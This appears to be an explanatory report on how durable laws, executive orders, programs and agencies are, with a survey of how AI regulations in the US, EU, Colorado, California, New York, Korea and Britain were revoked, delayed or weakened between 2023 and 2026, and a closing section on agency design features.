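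The 1% ending rate for programs is about a quarter of the rate Lewis found for agencies, which fits governments' tendency to close an agency but keep its work. Programs were more likely to be altered than ended. Cuts, changes and terminations were all more common when control of Congress switched parties, and terminations spiked in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied which major federal laws Congress later amends. They found that laws passed by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer in their original form than laws passed by diverse ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at passage both made a law less durable. This goes against the common advice to seek support from both parties to make a law last. A broad coalition often has to accept vague or awkward compromises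 that many members later want to revise, while a unified majority can write the policy it wants and make it harder to change. But amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so going unamended isn't necessarily better for a law.

A party that passes a law alone gives its opponents a reason to repeal it. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead collected major repeals from more than 130 years of American history. They searched old newspapers and reference books because no official list exists. They describe their survival model of these repeals in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015).

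The risk of repeal was highest when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently come to power after a long time in the minority. Each condition strengthened the effect of the other. When Republicans won both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, a one-standard-deviation increase in unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208% increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, more unity made no difference, presumably because it had already repealed what it most disliked. Republican Congresses went on to repeal several major laws, including Glass-Steagall, which had separated ordinary banking from investment banking since 1933.

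Repeal was also more likely as the coalition that passed the law lost seats, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war. The Niskanen Center's speaker said that in Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, a law's risk of repeal rises for some time after the president signs it. Federal programs, agencies and major laws therefore all seem to have an early period of higher risk, although the studies differ on how long it lasts.

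#### When repeal becomes a campaign

Famous repeal campaigns are rare, and most have failed. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify three major campaigns against domestic federal measures since 1900. The campaign against Prohibition succeeded in 1933, fourteen years after the states ratified the ban. Trade unions and Democrats have never managed to repeal a clause in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states restrict union membership rules, although the Democratic platform attacked all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980. Republicans began campaigning against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in 2010 and lost the decisive fight in Congress in 2017.

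Prohibition was a constitutional amendment, the hardest kind of American law to remove. Repealing it took two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It was still repealed, because enforcement depended on the public and the states, and people kept drinking while states often would not cooperate.

The Affordable Care Act had no such barrier. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes on repeal in the six years before they controlled both chambers and the presidency, according to the publisher's description of Ragusa and Birkhead's book *Congress in Reverse*. By then, millions of people had health insurance through the law, and a few Republican senators would not vote to repeal it. In December 2017, however, Congress reduced the penalty for going without insurance to zero but left the requirement to buy it in the statute.

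#### Why some reforms unravel

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied whether reforms last after they pass. He focused on laws that give a small benefit to nearly everyone at the expense of organised groups. Once public attention fades, those groups ask for their privileges back. For example, the tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions in return for lower rates, but Congress later raised the rates again and added new exemptions one at a time.

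Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, held up much better. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, so opponents had no friendly agency to work through. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hub airports, and new carriers entered the market. Within a few years, the industry that had resisted the reform had invested too much in the new system to want the old one back. Patashnik concludes that a reform is safest when it breaks up the institutions behind the old policy and gives powerful people a stake in the new one.

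Patashnik's finding is close to Coate and Morris's theory and harder to square with Freitas-Groff's finding that policies don't build their own support. Patashnik studied a small number of large federal reforms with determined opponents, while most state referendums never attract such opponents. Inattention probably protects a law that nobody powerful wants to undo, but a law that an industry strongly opposes needs active defenders, because the industry will stay interested after the public loses interest.

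Besides being repealed or neglected, a law can become too hard to update. Merrill (2018) argues in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* that polarisation has made many important American statutes, including the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, almost impossible to amend. This makes them very secure against repeal, but it also leaves judges to decide how an old text applies to new circumstances.

### Executive orders

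An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government about how to carry out the law. A president can end an earlier order by signing a new one. To end a statute, Congress has to pass a repeal, which takes a majority in the House and usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The president must then sign the repeal, or two-thirds of both chambers must vote to override a veto.

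Suppose that after a few years the House, the Senate and the president each have a 50% chance of wanting to end a policy, independently of one another. An order then has a 50% chance of ending, and a statute has

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

These chances aren't independent, because one party often wins the House, Senate and presidency at once. That makes repeal more likely than this estimate, but the Senate's 60-vote rule makes it less likely.

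Despite this, presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders alone. About three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 have never been formally revoked. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change earlier orders, also counts smaller changes. It found that 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were later revoked, 21% amended and 9% superseded, meaning suspended or overtaken by another order. Because some orders fall into more than one group, the share altered in any way was 50%. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote an order.

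An executive order is most likely to be revoked in its early years. It has about an 11% chance of revocation during the next full presidential term, or about 2.9% a year. If that rate stayed constant, presidents would revoke more than two-thirds of orders within forty years. They have actually revoked a much smaller share, so the rate must fall steeply as orders age.

Many orders still formally in force, however, have no practical effect. In 1986 a single order by Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier ones, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. That order accounts for about 23% of the revocations in the data for *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017), a survival analysis of orders from 1937 to 2013. Dating the end of those orders to 1986 makes many of them look decades more durable than they were.

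#### Which orders presidents revoke

Presidents mostly revoke orders they disagree with. An order's chance of being revoked during a presidential term rises by about 4.5 percentage points, against a baseline of 11%, when the new president is from the other party. The chance is also about 3 points higher for orders issued by a president whose party controlled Congress. These orders tend to be less moderate, so a successor from the other party has more to object to.

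Maltzman and Shipan found the opposite for statutes, which were more durable when unified coalitions passed them. This is probably because a unified party's opponents would need control of Congress to change its statutes, but only the presidency to revoke its executive orders.

Congress and public opinion also restrain presidents from undoing earlier orders. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents were less likely to alter an order when they faced a hostile or internally cohesive Congress, or strong public disapproval. Congress can respond to a change it dislikes with hearings, budget cuts or a new law. Courts can also overturn an order, but finding a plaintiff with the right to sue is difficult.

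Policy on some subjects goes back and forth as presidents replace earlier executive orders. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* describes this pattern in government secrecy. Jimmy Carter replaced Richard Nixon's order on classifying documents in 1978 to make documents more open, Ronald Reagan tightened the rules again in 1982, Bill Clinton loosened them in 1995, and Barack Obama issued his own version in 2009. The four replaced orders lasted roughly 6, 4, 13 and 14 years, but an order on classification was in force throughout.

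New presidents have also begun to revoke more orders at once. In their first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump 11 of Obama's. When Trump returned in January 2025, he revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda with a single order. Estimates from data that end in 2013 or 2021 may therefore overstate how long orders issued now will last.

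#### Effects that outlast the order

An executive order's effects can continue after a president revokes it. In 2015 Obama issued an order recalling certain military equipment, such as tracked armoured vehicles, that the federal government had given to local police. The Defense Department destroyed much of it, and in Michigan the National Guard used some vehicles for target practice. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the vehicles were gone and the supply of such equipment to police did not increase.

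Presidents have revoked about 21% of the executive orders that directly release, move or assign government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. A president gains less from revoking an order if that won't reverse what the order has already done. An order that only sets up a procedure, such as a duty to report, has far fewer lasting effects.

An executive order can also create its own defenders. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that a weak interest group may depend on a sympathetic president to act first. If the action strengthens the group, later opposition softens and the policy can last. For the same reason, an order that hasn't had time to benefit anyone before the next election has few defenders.

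### Laws with an expiry date

A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless its supporters win votes in both chambers to keep it. With an ordinary law, opponents have to win those votes to end it. Legislators may renew an expiring law for another period, change it or make it permanent.

A law that needs repeated renewal must have a very high chance of renewal each time to survive as often as federal programs do. If a law expires every five years and has a chance r of renewal each time, its chance of lasting beyond year twenty is r⁴, because it must be renewed four times. If r is 90%, that chance is 66%. To match the 85% of federal programs that Berry, Burden and Howell found surviving for twenty years, r would have to be 96%.

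The American ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" took effect in September 1994 and was set to expire after ten years. President Bush had said he supported renewing it, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to attach a renewal to another bill. The Senate then rejected the whole bill, and the ban expired that September without Congress ever voting to repeal it.

Other sunset clauses have led to permanent laws. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended them, then made 14 permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. The expiry dates forced Congress to debate whether to keep the provisions, but only once for most of them.

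Renewal can also become routine, with lawmakers extending a law without updating it. The main temporary parts of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress renewed these parts in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006, the last time by 98 votes to none in the Senate. It did not update the formula for choosing those states and counties in 2006, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down because it still relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s.

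Missing a renewal deadline often changes nothing, because Congress can keep funding a program after its authorisation expires. Congress usually authorises spending on a program for a fixed number of years and votes the money separately. The Congressional Budget Office counted about $516 billion of spending in 2024 on activities whose authorisation had expired. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) see missed renewals as a sign that congressional committees can no longer process enough information, and not only as a result of party conflict. The effect of an expiry clause depends on whether it ends a legal power or only the authorisation to spend money. A surveillance power stops when its clause takes effect, but a research program can continue for decades if Congress keeps funding it.

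These well-known cases give no general renewal rate, but they suggest that renewal depends heavily on whether a law has committed supporters at the deadline, including some who control the legislature's timetable.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and referendums compared

Regulations are usually harder to undo than executive orders and easier to undo than statutes. Agencies write them under powers that statutes give them. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final decision, whether it is issuing a rule or repealing one. In 1983 the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from scrapping a car safety rule because the agency had not given adequate reasons. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day but usually needs a year or more to remove a regulation.

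Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a recent agency rule by simple majorities in both chambers, without a filibuster, if the president agrees. Congress did this only once before 2017, then sixteen times in 2017 and 2018, mostly against rules from Obama's last months in office. The agency may not issue a substantially similar rule afterwards unless a new law allows it. A rule that takes effect shortly before a change of government is therefore much easier to overturn than one that has been in effect for a year or two.

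| Kind of rule | Who can end it | Measured durability |
|---|---|---|
| State policy that narrowly passed a referendum | Voters, and in many states the legislature | Just under 80% in force after 100 years (Freitas-Groff) |
| Federal program | Congress and the president | About 1% a year end outright in the first decade, and 4–5% a year change or end; 15% end within 20 years (Berry, Burden and Howell) |
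| Federal regulation | The agency, after public comment; Congress, soon after the rule appears | No comparable rate |
| Executive order | The president alone | About 11% revoked in the next full term; 31% of those from 1949–2013 revoked and 50% altered in some way (*Between Two Fires*) |

In their early years, executive orders end at nearly three times the rate of federal programs. The gap is smaller than the difference in legal protection would suggest, because most orders concern matters the next president doesn't care about. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long an order will last if its subject divides the parties.

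The table also can't show how long the same policy would have lasted in a different form. Presidents often use orders for policies that Congress would not pass, and those policies already have strong opponents. When asked about federal regulations, Freitas-Groff guessed that they would follow roughly the same pattern as the referendums he studied. But he expected the original vote to matter less when the terms of a policy are easy to negotiate, as they are with taxes and much of what Congress does, because the losing side more often gets a weaker version later.

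## What has happened to AI laws and orders since 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad American policy on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### What outlived Biden's order

Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main requirement for companies applied to anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, probably more than any model had used at the time. These developers had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and share their safety test results. The requirement took effect in late January 2024 and lasted about a year. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to require quarterly reports, but it had not finished it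 when Biden left office.

Three days after the revocation, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and drop whatever conflicted with his own policy. Much of it survived:

- The AI Safety Institute kept testing models under its new names.
- Agencies kept their chief AI officers. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, but the new rules still required the post and still demanded safeguards for high-impact uses.
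- A pilot scheme that gives academic researchers computing power for AI continued.
- NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI remained available, although Trump's AI plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework on AI risk.

The new administration kept the measures it could use itself and ended the duty on companies. In June 2026, it set up a voluntary review of new models before their release.

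### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start on four dates between February 2025 and August 2027. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, came first. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of serious harm. The longest list of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that choose job applicants, decide on loans or control safety equipment. Their makers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems.

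In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. But on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually called the digital omnibus on AI. The proposal was part of a series of ten packages to simplify EU law, which the Commission began after a call by EU leaders, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

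The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Parliament and the member governments dropped the link to standards and made those deadlines the fixed start dates. Parliament approved the law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

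| Duty | Original start | Start now | Change of substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | The same | Two bans added, from 2 December 2026 |
| Training staff to understand AI | February 2025 | The same | Softened |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The same | None of note |
| Marking AI-made content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market | None |
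| High-risk systems that stand alone | August 2026 | December 2027 | Some duties simplified |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | Machinery moved to its own law |

#### Cuts and additions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the omnibus, also changes what some duties require. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The regulation narrows the definition of "safety component", so some AI systems inside products, such as those that only improve convenience or performance, are no longer classed as high-risk. Machinery makers will follow AI requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery law by August 2028.

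The delay also lets some systems avoid the duties after the new start date. If a company has put a type of high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program first sold in October 2026 would have had to comply under the old date, but its maker can now sell further copies for years without doing so. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies update most AI software often, which should limit the use of this exemption, but they can still benefit from it by launching before December 2027 and then changing little.

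The omnibus strengthened other parts of the Act. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the systems are meant for that purpose or lack reasonable safeguards against it. It gives the EU's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and lets the office inspect premises and impose fines. It left almost unchanged the duties on the most powerful models, which are the part of the Act closest to the safety institutes' work.

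#### The reasons for the delay, and its critics

The lawmakers' main reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself what the Act means by adequate data or oversight, and the authorities may disagree. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

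Some delay is reasonable where the authorities that would carry out inspections do not yet exist. But the EU AI Act never made its duties conditional on standards, and industry experts hold many of the seats on the committees that write those standards. Some of these experts work for companies that benefit if late standards postpone the law. In November 2025, civil liberties groups attacked the wider omnibus package as a historic retreat on digital rights.

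Other critics think the omnibus did too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels merely bought itself time. If she is right, the same companies will still be complaining about the same things in 2027. The Commission proposed the first postponement about eight and a half months before the deadline. On the same timetable, a proposal to postpone the December 2027 deadline would come in about March 2027. The lawmakers seem to have foreseen this, since they told the Commission in the omnibus to have guidance and standards ready in time "to avoid further delays".

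### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in May 2024. It required companies that made or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. They also had to run risk programmes and assess each system's effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but asked the legislature to change it, because he thought it created a "complex compliance regime".

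Colorado's AI bias law was to apply from February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed it to the end of June 2026 to leave time for revisions, StateScoop reported. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the law. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected racial and other groups. This was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

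Colorado's attorney general, a Democrat, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and the court ordered him not to enforce the law until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement passed in that legislative session, so it suspended enforcement of the successor before legislators had introduced it.

Colorado legislators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May 2026, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 act had been law for two years, but it will never take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes.

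The new law requires much less of companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the requirements that were dropped. People still have the right to know when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, and to receive an explanation within 30 days if the decision goes against them. They can also correct wrong data and ask for a person to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Until 2030 the attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

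Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The new law may reflect what legislators learned from two years of objections, and the near-unanimous vote suggests that many people who wanted some protection could accept it. But legislators voted under pressure from industry, a federal lawsuit and a deadline seven weeks away, so the vote is weak evidence of what they would have chosen otherwise. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also connects the change to the EU's delay and to efforts in Washington to override state laws, and a government can find it easier to defend weakening or delaying its rules after another has done so.

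Colorado's replacement law is due to apply on 1 January 2027. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October, but enforcement was still suspended that month, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Unless the court rules in time, companies will have duties in January that nobody can enforce.

### California and New York

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law on safety frameworks. It also protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days.

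SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after it was signed, and its main duties are still in force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far, and without public enforcement it has not been seriously tested.

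New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an office to oversee developers. The law applies from 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state laws, so it cannot be enforced yet.

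Hochul justified the changes by saying that states should have matching rules while Congress had none. Matching rules save companies work, but the more cautious state gives up whatever the other left out, in this case the power to stop a dangerous release.

### Attempts to override the states

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state laws by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress did not mention preemption. A president cannot override a state law by executive order alone, because executive orders only instruct the federal government.

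In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules, and that having so many would help China. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, and two Republicans negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. One of them then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many Republicans disliked the ban too, partly because their own states had AI laws and partly because it set no federal rules to replace them. An attempt to add a ban to the yearly defence bill failed that autumn.

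In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. States with listed laws risked losing some broadband money. The order criticised Colorado's law in particular, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) sees the Justice Department's part in the xAI case as consistent with the order. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal AI law.

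On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The override would cover laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would therefore be more likely to affect the California and New York laws, which regulate developers, than Colorado's, which mainly concerns how businesses use AI.

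In return, the draft would require audits of the leading AI developers twice a year. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). These terms are stricter than anything in the state laws the draft would displace. Proposals from little more than a year earlier would have ended state rules without replacing them.

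Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, although members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Bills that do not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In July, Illinois passed a law that requires large developers to disclose risks and undergo independent audits (NewsTalk 600 KCOL, *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law*, 2026). Since October, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, Mills reports. The threat of preemption may have helped weaken Colorado's law, but it has not stopped other states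 from passing new ones.

A three-year override would in theory only suspend the state laws, so California could enforce SB 53 again if Congress let the override expire. But by then companies would have adapted to the federal rules and would lobby for an extension. How much the states lost would depend on whether the federal duties survived along with the override.

### Korea's grace period and Britain's missing bill

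South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, manage the risks of AI in areas such as health care and lending, and take extra safety measures for the most powerful models. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000).

Before the start date, the science ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year. Start-ups had complained that they did not understand what the law required, and the ministry said it wanted to give companies time to prepare. Civil society groups objected that the law already did little for people harmed by AI. The duties are binding in December 2026, but a company that ignores them will normally not be fined until 2027 at the earliest. Because the fine is so small, it may matter more that officials are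 also holding back on investigations, which would show who is complying.

Britain planned an AI law but never introduced a bill. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would turn the companies' voluntary agreements into law and make the safety institute independent of ministers. The government expected to publish a bill within months. It delayed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and later said it wanted a broader one that might also settle a dispute over copyright. The department that worked on the bill has since been abolished.

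Kyle's plan and SB 1047 never became law, so a count of weakened or repealed laws would not include them. The most demanding proposals are probably the most likely to fail before becoming law, so looking only at enacted laws makes AI regulation as a whole seem more secure than it is.

### Whether laws are weakest before they apply

Colorado, New York, Korea and the EU all weakened AI laws before the main duties began. Many of these laws have spent most of the time since they passed waiting to apply, so more weakenings would be expected in that period even if laws were no more likely to be weakened then than later. The risk in the two periods can be compared by dividing the number of weakenings in each by the years that laws spent in it, which gives a hazard rate.

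The table counts time up to 5 December 2026. It lists three parts of the EU AI Act separately because they have different dates. A postponement, a repeal, or a cut in duties or penalties counts as a weakening.

| Measure | Years waiting | Weakened while waiting | Years in force | Weakened in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 (revoked) |
| EU bans and staff training | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1 (training duty softened) |
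| EU duties on general-purpose models | 1.1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| EU high-risk duties | 2.5 | 1 (postponed) | 0 | 0 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | 2.0 | 2 (postponed, then replaced) | 0 | 0 |
| Colorado's 2026 act | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| California's SB 53 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1.5 | 1 (ban and fines cut) | 0 | 0 |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | 1.1 | 1 (fines deferred) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | 9.7 | 5 | 6.1 | 2 |

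The rates are

waiting: 5 / 9.7 ≈ 0.52 a year

in force: 2 / 6.1 ≈ 0.33 a year

The rate of weakening was only slightly higher during the waiting periods. If weakenings were equally likely at any time, there would still be a more than 40% chance of at least five of the seven falling in those periods. Leaving out the executive order, which a president could end alone, lowers the rate in force to about 0.2 a year and widens the gap, but leaves only six weakenings. The cases are also not independent, because one law supplies three of the rows and legislators in one place watched what happened in the others. Adding the Biden administration's rule on exporting AI chips, which the Commerce Department dropped in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, would strengthen the pattern a little.

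There are three reasons to expect the pattern to be real. A law that does not yet apply, like a new executive order, has not yet benefited anyone who would defend it, but companies can already estimate what it will cost them. Legislators can also present a delay as a technical matter. Finally, once companies have paid to comply, many may lose interest in repeal, as the airlines did after deregulation.

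However, legislatures tend to give the longest lead times to the most burdensome laws, which would attract opposition whenever they took effect. California gave companies three months to do something that the largest were mostly doing already. Colorado gave employers, banks and hospitals almost two years to build risk programmes that many did not have. Comparing the two laws therefore can't show whether a shorter lead time would have saved Colorado's.

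The number of companies a law affects may matter as much as the wait before it takes effect. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's act applied to thousands of ordinary businesses, many of which employed people locally and could contact a legislator directly. The EU's duties on powerful models and California's SB 53 apply to a small number of developers, and both took effect on time and have kept their main requirements. New York's law is the exception, because it also covered only large developers but still lost its strongest rule.

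## Which design features make institutions and rules last longer

Several AI laws lost their strongest duties before they took effect, and ministers changed the purposes of safety institutes without asking a legislature. Founders can try to prevent such changes by creating a body by statute, giving its leaders fixed terms, or securing funding that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. Researchers have measured how well some of these features work for American federal agencies, but have done little similar research on laws or company promises.

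*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) covers almost the same agencies as Lewis's earlier work and records which protections from the president each one had. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) follows the 63 federal bodies that began under Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal between 1933 and 1936. Only 16 of them still existed in 2007. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) tracks which of 142 independent agencies, which sit outside the cabinet departments, ended between 1933 and 2011.

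The table converts their published coefficients into changes in the hazard, compared with similar agencies that lack the feature.

| Feature | Created 1946–97 (Lewis) | New Deal bodies (Boin and colleagues) | Independent agencies (van Witteloostuijn and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | 46% lower | No clear effect | 36% lower for each step up a four-step scale of legal origin |
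| Board or commission in charge | About double | Higher until about age 6½, then lower | No clear effect |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 37% lower (weak evidence) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Limit on members from one party | 54% lower (weak evidence) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Place outside any larger agency | Not measured | Higher until about age 5½, then lower | All had it |
| Money outside the usual channels | 70% lower if exempt from the president's budget review | Not measured | No clear effect of own revenue |
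| Temporary task or end date | Over four times as high | No clear effect | About three times as high |

### A founding statute

A president can close a body that an earlier president created by order, but closing one that Congress created normally takes a new law. In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last fifty.

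The New Deal bodies don't clearly show that creating a body by statute makes it last longer. Those that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average and the rest 23, but the difference disappeared once Boin and his co-authors accounted for other features. Their sample of 63 bodies is too small to rule out that a statute halves the risk of a body ending.

The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment protected it from the president but not from Congress. Congress passed the law in 1972 and placed the office in the legislative branch, where the president had no control over its budget. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In 1995 the new Republican majority funded only the cost of shutting the office down, and it closed that September. Congress never repealed the law, so the office could reopen if Congress funded it again. A House committee proposed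 $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

President Kennedy created USAID, the American foreign aid agency, by executive order in 1961, and Congress gave it a basis in statute in 1998. It survived a serious effort to eliminate it in 2001. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump froze most foreign aid, and within weeks his officials had put most of the agency's staff on leave. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the end of 83% of its programmes. The State Department took over what remained on 1 July, although Congress had passed no law to abolish the agency.

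A federal judge ruled in March 2025 that the way officials were dismantling USAID probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order. Even a final victory for the plaintiffs would have come too late for most of the staff and programmes. A president can't lawfully abolish an agency established by statute without Congress, but the statute can't make him run it well, and courts may work more slowly than officials can dismiss people.

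### Commissions, fixed terms and distance from the president

Congress often puts a regulator under a commission whose members serve staggered terms, and limits how many may belong to one party. A new president then has to wait for seats to fall vacant before changing the agency's direction.

Lewis argues that an agency the president can't easily steer should last longer because it stays closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress little reason to close it. The political center of Congress shifts slowly, while the presidency can change sides abruptly. Fixed terms and party limits are associated with longer agency lives even though they don't make an agency legally harder to close, which supports this explanation. However, Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed that those of insulated agencies were closer to Congress's views.

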